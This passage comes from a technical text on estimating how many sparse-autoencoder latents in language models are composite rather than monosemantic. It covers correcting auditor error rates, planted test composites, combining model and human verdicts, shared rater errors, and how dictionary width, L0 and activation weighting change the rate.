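The formula can also give a negative rate. If auditors with a specificity of 0.9 flag 8% of latents, the corrected rate is −4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. The auditors may have flagged unusually few latents by chance, or their specificity may be higher than the researchers thought.

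The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. At J = 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of two in the corrected rate, and at J = 0.1 it becomes ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of 0.09 for the language model Mistral Large when it judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, where verdicts carry no information and the correction would divide by zero.

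The same judge had a J of 0.38 on another model's answers in the same subject, so error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Suppose auditors flag 25% of the latents in each of two dictionaries as composite. Their sensitivity is 0.6 in both, but their specificity is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. The composite rates are then 30% and 12.5%, but researchers who measured the error rates on one dictionary and used them for both would report no difference. Fiedler found a case in which sharing error rates between two models gave a confident comparison in the wrong direction.

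### Adding the sampling error

The auditors usually see only a sample of the list. If they flag x of n latents, the Wilson interval for the flagged rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ = x/n and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 flagged latents out of 100, it runs from about 13% to 29%. Unlike the simplest intervals, it never extends below 0% or above 100%, which is useful when few latents are flagged.

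This interval is for the flagged rate, so it needs the same correction. If sensitivity is exactly 0.6 and specificity is exactly 0.9, the corrected rate also happens to be 20%, but its interval runs from 7% to 38%. This interval is twice as wide because the correction divides by a J of 0.5.

In practice, researchers also have to estimate the error rates from latents whose status they know. If they use $m_1$ composite latents and $m_0$ monosemantic ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

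$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right]$$

With 50 latents of each kind, Lee and colleagues' small-sample version of the interval runs from 0% to about 42%. Auditing more latents reduces only the first term in the brackets, so the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points even if the auditors examined an unlimited number.

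The specificity term is six times as large as the sensitivity term in this example, so most of the known latents should be monosemantic. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best split, which for 100 known latents is about 71 monosemantic and 29 composite. That split would reduce the 14-point margin only to about 13, so a precise estimate needs more known latents or better auditors.

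### Planted composites

Latents whose status is known are hard to find. The planted cases suggested for blind audits could supply the composite ones, but none of the rating studies used them. The design below is therefore a proposal, and nobody has yet tested its accuracy on latents.

1. The researchers pick two latents that respond to different concepts, with no concept on the agreed list covering both.
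2. They choose a share for the second concept, such as 20%, and merge 32 examples of one latent with 8 of the other. They select both sets by the same protocol as for real latents.
3. They rescale the activation strengths so that the numbers don't reveal which latent an example came from.
4. They mix the planted composites with real latents and don't tell the auditors how many there are.

The share of planted composites that the auditors flag estimates their sensitivity. It doesn't matter much if one of the two original latents was already composite, because the merged set still contains at least two concepts.

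Specificity is harder to measure, because merging examples can't produce a monosemantic latent. Researchers could use latents that experts have judged monosemantic after reading several hundred examples each, but the experts may have missed a second concept. Researchers could also collect texts about one concept and present them as a latent's examples. These would lack the stray weak activations that can lead auditors to flag a real monosemantic latent as composite, so the measured specificity would probably be too high.

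Mistakes in the reference verdicts can cause large errors in an auditor's estimated sensitivity. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines this problem in medical tests. When 10% of patients have the disease and the reference labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a test's estimated sensitivity can be wrong by as much as 0.37. The same would happen if experts with these error rates provided the reference verdicts for 1,000 latents, 100 of them composite. The experts would correctly label 90 latents composite and wrongly label 45 monosemantic ones composite. An auditor who correctly judged those 45 to be monosemantic would appear to have missed a third of the composites. Planted composites avoid this problem because the researchers made them and know they are composite.

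Artificial composites made by pairing random latents may be easier to recognise than real ones. Two latents chosen at random might respond to Arabic script and to coffee, which are easy to tell apart. A real composite may join concepts that often occur together or whose names share a string of letters, as "coffee" and "coffin" do, and its second concept may appear only among weak activations. Similarly, medical tests tend to perform better on patients with advanced disease than on those with early symptoms.

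If planted composites are easier to detect than real ones, the corrected rate will be too low. Suppose auditors flag 25% of real latents with a specificity of 0.9, and they catch 80% of planted composites but only 50% of real composites. A correction based on the planted composites gives 21%, but the true rate is 37.5%.

Researchers could make planted composites harder to detect by merging latents that respond to the same word or have similar decoder directions, or by taking the second concept's examples only from weak activations. They should report sensitivity separately for each kind of composite and each share, since nobody knows which kinds are common among real composites.

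Experts could check the auditors' judgments by thoroughly re-examining some of the real latents. They would need to include a random sample of latents that the auditors cleared as well as ones the auditors flagged. If they re-examined only flagged latents, they would find none of the composites the auditors had missed, and the auditors' sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

### Combining model and human verdicts

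A language model can judge thousands of latents, while people can check perhaps a few hundred. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine the two in a study of peer reviews. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of review comments as similar or not. On 164 pairs with reference labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to its classifications of a much larger set, assuming its error rates were constant across 65,704 pairs. They resampled whole papers to compute confidence intervals, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. An audit of several dictionaries could resample whole dictionaries or layers for the same reason.

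Suppose a model judges 5,000 random latents from a list and flags 25%. People check another 200 random latents, which the model also judges:

| | People say composite | People say monosemantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Model clears | 16 | 136 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Measured against the human verdicts, the model has a sensitivity of 24/40, or 0.6, and a specificity of 136/160, or 0.85. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a composite share of 0.10/0.45, or 22%.

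*Prediction-powered inference* instead subtracts the model's average error on the checked latents, without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

$$\hat\pi = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here m is the number of checked latents, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the model's and the human verdicts on latent j, with 1 for composite and 0 for monosemantic. The model flagged 24% of the 200 checked latents as composite and people flagged 20%, a difference of 4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 25% gives an estimate of 21%.

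A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the model's verdicts receive. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple calculation gives nearly the same result. The model flagged 25% of the 5,000 latents as composite and cleared the rest. People judged 50% of the flagged latents and 10.5% of the cleared ones to be composite, so the estimated share for all 5,000 is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10.5% = 20.4%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
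|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts alone | 25% | 1.2, ignoring the model's errors |
| Human verdicts alone | 20% | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 22% | 12 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 21% | 6.3 |
| Refined version | 20.4% | 5.0 |

With a model this inaccurate, two of the three combined methods are less precise than using the human verdicts alone. The refined version is slightly more precise, and its 5,000 model verdicts help about as much as 40 extra human verdicts would. If the model had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, the refined version's margin would fall to about 3.3 points. Matching that without the model would take about 570 human verdicts.

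The ranking of the methods holds beyond these numbers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that the refined version is as precise as the best possible method for yes-or-no verdicts.

Model verdicts often save less human work than their accuracy suggests. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions and used the Rogan–Gladen correction. This would have needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. A model that called every latent non-composite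 would be 80% accurate on the 200 latents above, but its J would be zero.

The choice of method also depends on where the checked latents come from. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, prediction-powered inference relies on how researchers drew the checked sample, not on assumptions about the model's errors. The sample must represent the list, so it can't include planted composites. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use planted composites if the error rates are the same on planted and real latents. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set, then uses them to adjust a hypothesis test on the large set. This would suit testing, for example, whether a dictionary's composite rate is below 10%.

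If people check latents from several groups, such as those the model judged with high and low confidence, the number checked from each group should be proportional to the group's size. When Choi and colleagues simulated 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers this way, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. With equal numbers from each group, the error was 4.6 points, because too many of the checks went to small groups.

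### When people and models make the same mistakes

The main objection to combining verdicts is that every method above treats the human verdicts as the truth. Suppose 300 of 1,000 latents are composite. In 150 of these, the second concept is obvious, while in the other 150 it appears only in a few weak examples. People and the model both flag exactly the 150 obvious ones. They agree perfectly, so kappa is 1, and the model's sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 1. Every method then gives a composite rate of 15%, half the true rate.

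Choi and colleagues extend their method to fallible human labels with a second Rogan–Gladen correction, which requires knowing people's error rates. For example, people called 20% of the 200 latents composite. If they catch only 60% of composites and never flag a monosemantic latent, the true rate is 33%. Recovering the model's own error rates also requires assuming that, for latents with the same true status, its mistakes are independent of people's. That assumption is doubtful when the model and the people read the same 20 examples.

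Evidence from other tasks suggests that raters often share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k raters are worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

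where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Human errors were correlated too, though less strongly. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, assuming that the annotators were interchangeable.

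Choosing different models doesn't prevent shared errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors remained despite differences in model family, prompt style or training seed. *C²R* checked its scores for SAE latents by replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, and the two models' scores correlated above 0.81 for every method. The scores therefore depend little on which of the two models is the judge, but both could miss the same second concepts.

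Researchers without any trusted verdicts can try to infer error rates from the overlap between several raters' verdicts. Auditors A and B, for example, each flagged 10 of the 100 latents, and five of these were the same. If they never flag monosemantic latents and miss composites independently, B caught five of the ten composites A found, which suggests that B catches half of all composites. Since B flagged 10, there would be 20 in total, more than the 15 the auditors found between them. If they tend to miss the same composites, there are more than 20.

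*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops this kind of approach and warns that people may make similar errors on long or difficult texts. Its method allows for shared causes of error if researchers can measure them. For latents, one likely cause is how rarely the second concept appears, which researchers can't measure until they have found that concept.

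Planted composites can test directly for shared errors. If people and the model each miss 40% of the planted composites and their errors are independent, both should miss the same one 16% of the time. If both miss it 30% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.58, and their two verdicts on a composite count as about 1.3 independent ones. The test would not detect shared errors that occur only on real composites.

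If auditors' errors may not be independent, researchers can report a range for the composite rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on sensitivity and specificity to bound the true rate, however the errors are related. For example, if auditors flag 25% of latents as composite, with sensitivity between 0.5 and 0.8 and specificity between 0.9 and 1, the true rate is between 21% and 50%, before allowing for sampling error.

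## Dictionary size, sparsity and which latents are counted

A count applies only to the dictionary the auditors examined, even if the raters made no errors. A dictionary with more latents, or one that uses fewer of them at a time, can have a different composite rate for the same model and text. The rate also depends on whether each latent counts once or is weighted by how much the SAE uses it.

### What a larger dictionary changes

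Extra latents lower the composite rate when they separate concepts that a small dictionary merges. But some only split existing latents into more specialised ones, as happened with the base64 latent. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports signs of the same splitting in its SAEs for Gemma 2, even though the wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity.

Splitting can change the composite rate without removing any composite latents. Suppose 190 of 1,000 latents judged monosemantic are composite. If a larger dictionary splits each of the 810 truly monosemantic latents in two and leaves the composite ones unchanged, the rate falls from 19% to 10.5% (190 of 1,810). If it splits only the composite latents, and each half still responds to both concepts, the rate rises to 32% (380 of 1,190).

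A larger dictionary also allows more feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on inputs where a more specific latent is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) summarise earlier work on this by Chanin and colleagues in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using the example of a latent for mathematics and one for algebra. Without absorption, a text about algebra activates both. If the algebra latent's direction also includes the direction for mathematics, the SAE can reconstruct the text with one active latent instead of two. Training favours using fewer active latents, so the mathematics latent stops activating on algebra.

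Absorption makes neither latent composite. The algebra latent is active only on algebra, and the mathematics latent is still active only on mathematics, although its label is now too broad. But if geometry and calculus also had their own latents, the mathematics latent might be active only on a few remaining topics, such as arithmetic puzzles and exam statistics, and an auditor could mistake these for two unrelated concepts.

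Hedging is a fault of dictionaries that are too small. If two concepts tend to occur together and only one has a latent, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing some of the missing concept into that latent. Suppose that a dictionary has a latent for astronauts but none for rockets, and that rockets appear in 60% of texts about astronauts and in very few others. Let the latent add the astronaut direction plus c times the rocket direction. If the two directions have length one and lie at right angles, the average squared error along the rocket direction, for texts about astronauts, is

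$$0.6(1-c)^2 + 0.4c^2$$

This is 0.6 when c is zero and reaches its minimum of 0.24 when c is 0.6. More generally, if the SAE's constant offset supplies the amount of rocket expected in other texts, the best value of c is the share of astronaut texts that mention rockets minus the share of other texts that do. The best c is positive if the concepts tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur separately.

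A hedged latent is composite only if it responds to rockets without astronauts. If the encoder uses the same mixed direction, a text about rockets alone gives 60% of the signal that a text about astronauts alone gives, which may or may not be enough to activate the latent. A larger dictionary can remove this kind of hedging by giving rockets their own latent, provided that the SAE's sparsity also allows both latents to be active at once.

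### Why widths need the same L0

L0, the average number of latents active on one token, can cause mixing even when the dictionary has a latent for every concept. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this using synthetic data with known features. The data had five features with directions at right angles, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two features on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four.

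An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It drifted away, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of feature 0. These components were negative if feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present. The researchers describe this as a form of hedging caused by too few active latents.

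A repeat of the test used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and latents for common features were especially bad. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. Reconstruction error did not reveal the mixing at low L0. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true directions.

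Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for SAEs trained on real models Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect sign of mixing. Most concepts are absent from any given token, so the directions of clean latents should mostly be unrelated to that token's activation vector. They projected each vector onto every latent's direction, ranked the projections and recorded the size of one well down the ranking. In the test with 50 features, this size was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For both models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near that L0 on more than 100 tasks of detecting a property of a text from a few latents. Many public SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

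These experiments measure a proxy for the composite rate. A latent whose direction contains a little of a second feature may never be active on that feature alone, and nobody checked this by reading the latents' activating examples. The experiments still show why comparing two dictionary sizes at different L0s is unsafe. If a study compared 16,000 latents at an L0 of 200 with 65,000 at an L0 of 50, the larger dictionary could have more composite latents only because its L0 was too low.

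Comparing dictionary sizes at a single L0 may not be enough, since that value might suit one size better than the other, or might not suit all the latents in one dictionary. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group of them were very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents became cleaner while others became more mixed. A better study would measure the composite rate at several L0s for each dictionary size.

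### When the best SAE mixes concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that mixing can be the best solution to the problem SAEs are trained to solve, so better training would not remove it. They call L0 the rate and the squared reconstruction error the distortion. They measure polysemanticity by comparing each latent's direction $d_i$ with the true concept directions $v_\ell$:

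$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that lies along one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and a latent midway between two concepts at right angles contributes 0.5.

Their most general result is that, for a given limit on error, a stricter limit on P can never lower the minimum L0. This requires no assumptions about the data, because adding a restriction can only remove options. But it doesn't show whether the stricter limit raises the minimum. To find out when it does, they assume that the concept directions are at right angles and that each latent adds an exact sum of concepts. The error on a text is then the number of concepts the SAE leaves out plus the number it wrongly adds.

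Suppose that, of 100 texts, 25 mention both rockets and astronauts, 10 mention only rockets, 5 only astronauts and 30 only tea. The other 30 mention none of them. The table gives the set of latents with the lowest total error for each dictionary size and each limit on the number of active latents. "Joint" means a latent that adds the directions for both rockets and astronauts.

| Latents in the dictionary | Maximum active on a text | Best set of latents | Total error |
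|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or 2 | Joint, tea | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | Joint, rockets, tea | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | Rockets, astronauts, tea | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Joint, rockets, astronauts, tea | 0 |

With three latents, the best dictionary keeps the concepts separate only if two latents can be active at once. If only one can be active, adding a fourth latent reduces the error to zero but doesn't remove the joint latent. Extra width can therefore fail to separate concepts when L0 is too low.

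However, the joint latent isn't necessarily composite. In the four-latent dictionary, it is active only on texts that mention both rockets and astronauts, so it is a conjunction. In the two-latent dictionary, activating it on a text about rockets alone adds the missing rockets but also wrongly adds astronauts, so the error is 1 whether the latent is on or off. Pressure to keep L0 low favours leaving it off. P depends only on directions, so it is the same whichever inputs activate the latent. The theory therefore concerns a proxy, and predicts mixed directions more firmly than composite latents.

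Mencattini and colleagues also disagree with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso about the cause of mixing. They argue that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Two concepts that are each present in 70% of texts, for example, will often occur together by chance. The disagreement may come partly from the SAE's constant offset, which the theory sets to zero. With an offset, an SAE can supply the average amount of a common concept on every text, so a latent needs to represent only departures from that average. Whether two concepts depart from their averages together does depend on their correlation.

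The simplest evidence for the theory comes from SAEs trained on synthetic data with 20 concepts, where lower polysemanticity came with a higher L0 or a higher error. On real SAEs, Mencattini and colleagues could only check whether existing metrics follow the predicted pattern, in which an SAE with both a lower L0 and a lower error than another should score as more polysemantic. For a set of SAEs on Gemma, the automated interpretability score from SAEBench gave the opposite ranking in 89% of such pairs, whereas a random score would do so in 50%. The best of the nine metrics, based on detecting concepts from a few latents, gave the opposite ranking in 35%.

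That result is weaker evidence against automated scores than it looks. The prediction concerns the best possible SAE of a fixed kind. Among well-trained SAEs of one size, a lower L0 normally comes with a higher error, so if one SAE in a pair is better on both, the two probably differ in size or in how well they were trained. A larger dictionary could have a lower L0, a lower error and fewer composite latents without contradicting the theory.

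### What studies of width have measured

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of two dictionary sizes in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For Gemma 2 2B, they used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and five datasets with labelled concepts, such as parts of speech or news topics. For each concept, they listed the 80 latents with the highest average activation. They divided the number of latents on every concept's list by the number on at least one.

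For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% for the model's own neurons and 18% for the smaller SAE. An overlap of 18% means that about 18 to 37 of the top 80 latents appeared on all four lists. The larger SAE had less overlap than the smaller one on every dataset, whether the researchers counted the top 80 latents or all active ones.

Overlap is a proxy that can mark a monosemantic latent as composite or miss a composite one. A latent that responds to the first word of a sentence may be active for all four parts of speech and still be monosemantic. A composite latent for Socrates and Los Angeles might appear only on the list for nouns. *Gemma Scope* reports that latents in larger dictionaries tend to be active less often. Such latents have fewer chances to appear under several concepts in a fixed amount of text.

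Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared how strongly each latent responds to different concepts. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a latent's activations on texts about concept i, M the average of the k distributions and H the entropy in bits. The separability of the latent is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On news topics, the average was 0.366 for neurons, 0.650 for the smaller SAE and 0.709 for the larger one. Across the five datasets, the larger SAE scored between 0.015 and 0.061 higher than the smaller one.

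A composite latent can also score well on this measure if it responds strongly to one topic and weakly to another, because its two distributions then barely overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues also give a score of 1 to any latent whose activations all fall under one concept, which happens by chance more often when latents are rarely active. The average score could therefore rise with dictionary size even if composite latents remained just as common.

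The two SAEs also differed in L0, which was 116 for the smaller and 93 for the larger. In a further experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues weakened latents in proportion to how specific their activations were to a target concept, and measured how much more the model's confidence fell on that concept than on others. Two SAEs with 65,000 latents, with L0s of 93 and 197, both did better on all five datasets than the 16,000-latent SAE with an L0 of 116. Since the two L0s lie on either side of 116, the difference in L0 probably doesn't explain the advantage. This is good evidence that the larger dictionary as a whole separates these concepts better, but the experiment didn't count composite latents.

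Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with between 8 and 128 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions (about 6,000 to 98,000). Accuracy on PS-Eval, their test of word senses, rose with dictionary size up to a ratio of about 64, or 49,000 latents, and then stopped improving. They kept the sparsity penalty fixed instead of L0, so the curve combines the effects of dictionary size and L0.

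Composite latents may have kept becoming rarer despite the plateau. If a larger dictionary splits a latent for outer space into one for astronauts and one for planets, two sentences that use "space" in the same sense may have different top latents, which PS-Eval counts as an error. Such errors could cancel out the gains from separating senses. Ait Hou and Hwa found nearly the same share of sense-blind latents at 32,000 and 128,000 latents. That share is closer to a composite rate than PS-Eval's score is, but it covers only ambiguous words.

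Tian and colleagues found that latents in larger dictionaries have lower sensitivity, the probability that a latent is active on text similar to its activating examples. (This is a property of a latent, unlike the sensitivity of an auditor.) For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating examples and wrote ten similar texts, and the score was the share of these that activated the latent. The test used no labels, so a bad label could not lower the score.

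In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most latents scored well. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were fair tests, annotators compared some of them with the original examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

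Average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased, both in 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 to a million latents and across seven smaller SAE designs. Absorption would cause this, but Tian and colleagues don't separate it from other causes. Sensitivity is weak evidence about the composite rate, because a latent that always responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles is composite but has perfect sensitivity. A latent that responds only to Socrates, but misses half the mentions, is monosemantic and has poor sensitivity.

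Their filter matters more for estimating the rate. They left out latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often failed to activate once the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent dictionary and 79% in the million-latent one. Suppose 20% of the latents that pass such a filter are composite and 5% of those that fail are, at both sizes. The rate for all latents is then 12% in the smaller dictionary and 8% in the larger one, but auditors who examine only the latents that pass would report 20% for both. If composites were instead more common among rarely active latents, the filter would hide an increase. A comparison of sizes should therefore report how many latents the filter removed at each size and, if possible, use more text for the larger dictionary.

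### Counting latents or counting activation

The rates so far count every latent once, so they can misstate how often a user encounters a composite one. To give more weight to the latents that are active most often and most strongly, we can use dominance, which Zhang and Wang define as the share of total latent activation on an input that comes from one latent:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} |f_j(x)|}$$

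Let $\bar\rho_i$ be latent i's average dominance over all inputs, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the latent is composite and 0 if it isn't. Among latents judged monosemantic, the share of activation that comes from composite latents is

$$\text{rate per unit of activation} = \frac{\sum_i \bar\rho_i\, c_i}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i}$$

Suppose that 10% of the latents carry 60% of the activation, and that 40% of them are composite, compared with 10% of the rest. If being composite is unrelated to dominance within each group, then

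$$\text{per latent: } 0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 13\%$$
$$\text{per unit of activation: } 0.6 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 28\%$$

Both figures are correct for the same dictionary and the same verdicts. If the dominant latents were less often composite than the rest, weighting would lower the rate instead.

Composite latents account for 28% of the activation, but their labels are wrong for only part of it. A composite latent labelled "Socrates" has the right label whenever the text is about Socrates. If the second concept supplies 20% of each composite latent's activation, labels that omit it are wrong for 5.6% of the total. For a monitor that responds to every activation, it is better to weight latents by how often they activate than by how strongly.

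The effect of weighting depends on how unevenly the SAE uses its latents. The ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of activation, and the top 30 supplied 13.0%. At the median for the top ten, if all ten were composite and composite latents supplied 10% of the remaining activation, the weighted rate would be 17%. In some of the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the top ten supplied over 30% of activation, so the same assumptions would give a rate over 37%.

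SAEs with a lower L0 tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few latents. For GPT-2 small, this was true of 17 of the 18 combinations of dictionary size and architecture. Comparing weighted rates between two dictionary sizes therefore also requires matched L0s, or the weights will differ for reasons unrelated to size.

### Are dominant latents less monosemantic?

Zhang and Wang used DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) to test whether dominant latents have worse labels. They ranked each SAE's latents by average dominance and sampled from each quarter of the ranking. An explainer labelled each sampled latent from examples that strongly activated it. Zhang and Wang then divided inputs into three groups by how strongly they activated the latent. Each test question contained one input from each group, and a scorer had to rank the three by activation strength using only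 the label. A latent's score is the share of questions on which the scorer got the whole order right. Guessing gives about 17%, because three inputs have six possible orders.

This task has two advantages over deciding whether a text activates a latent. Every question includes a strongly activating text, so a scorer that always answers "inactive" can't give a rare latent a good score. The label also has to predict how strongly the latent activates, which is why DAME beat the yes-or-no methods in the earlier test with 80 synthetic latents. In that test, a method that predicts activation on a numerical scale picked the correct label for 67 latents, while DAME picked it for all 80.

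DAME can also be more sensitive to an omitted concept. Suppose the weakest text in each question is unrelated to the latent, and the other two are each about Socrates 80% of the time and about Los Angeles 20% of the time. A perfect scorer with the label "Socrates" gets the order right whenever both are about Socrates, which happens in 64% of questions. If only the middle text is about Los Angeles, the scorer has to guess the order of that text and the unrelated one. If only the strongest text is about Los Angeles, the scorer gets the order wrong, and if both are, it guesses the order of all three. The expected score is about 73%, whereas the same label had a balanced accuracy of 90% on detection. But DAME doesn't count concepts either, so the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would score 100% if it also conveyed which texts activate the latent more strongly.

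Zhang and Wang applied DAME to over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs. The average score was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically clear (p < 10⁻⁷), but its standardised size is 0.28, which researchers usually call small.

The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of SAEs, and chance alone could explain most of the cases in which it did as well or better. With 28,000 latents from 600 SAEs, each SAE contributes about 47, or 12 per quarter. If the scores of individual latents vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated gap for one SAE has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Even if the true gap were 2.3 points in every SAE, the dominant quarter would then score lower in only about 63% of them.

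The gap varied much more between architectures. The table gives average scores in percent, and the last column compares the most dominant quarter with the other three quarters combined.

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| PAnneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
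| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

For JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, the difference was in the other direction and not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that their default settings may have given these two designs an unusually high L0. This explanation would fit the finding that activation is less concentrated at high L0, but only a comparison at matched L0s could confirm it. The overall figure of 2.3 points averages over designs that gave different results, so it depends on how many SAEs of each design they included.

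On average, the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active about equally often, when they allowed longer labels on 28 SAEs, and when they tried every pairing of two explainers and two scorers on six SAEs. A lower score can still have causes other than a second concept. A dominant latent may respond to one thing that is hard to describe, such as a position in a sentence, or its activation strength may depend on details that the label leaves out.

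The gap is therefore hard to convert into a difference in composite rates. If it came only from composite latents with incomplete labels like the one above, each would score 27 points lower with a perfect scorer, so a gap of 2.3 points would mean that such latents were about 8 percentage points more common in the dominant quarter. With a scorer that correctly ranks only 65% of the questions that fit a label, each would score about 15 points lower, and the same gap would mean a difference of about 16 percentage points. If the gap came entirely from latents that are hard to describe, composite rates might not differ at all. The 40% and 10% in the weighting example are far more extreme than anything DAME has established.

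Synthetic data provide more direct evidence. Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on data with known concepts and checked whether each latent was active only within a single concept. They didn't penalise a latent for missing part of its concept, so absorption wouldn't count against it, and they corrected for common concepts covering more inputs by chance. Dominant latents did worse overall, with a p-value of about one in a trillion. If the test counted how many of the 210 SAEs showed the difference, that p-value would correspond to roughly three in four. The single-concept check needs no label or language model, and a latent that responds to two separate concepts would score badly on it. Of these results, this is the closest to a composite rate, but it comes from small SAEs on artificial data, and the p-value doesn't measure how large the difference is.

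Dominant latents were also more likely to be near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent. If one composite latent is split into three, a count per latent includes the same fault three times. The rate per unit of activation is less affected because the three latents share the activation.

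An audit can estimate both rates from one set of verdicts if it samples dominant latents more heavily. In the example with 13% and 28%, a random sample of 200 latents would contain only about 20 from the dominant tenth. The margin of error would be about 13 percentage points for the rate per unit of activation and under 5 for the rate per latent. Drawing 100 latents from the dominant tenth and 100 from the rest, then weighting the two groups by their true shares, would reduce the first margin to about 6 points and raise the second only to about 5.4.
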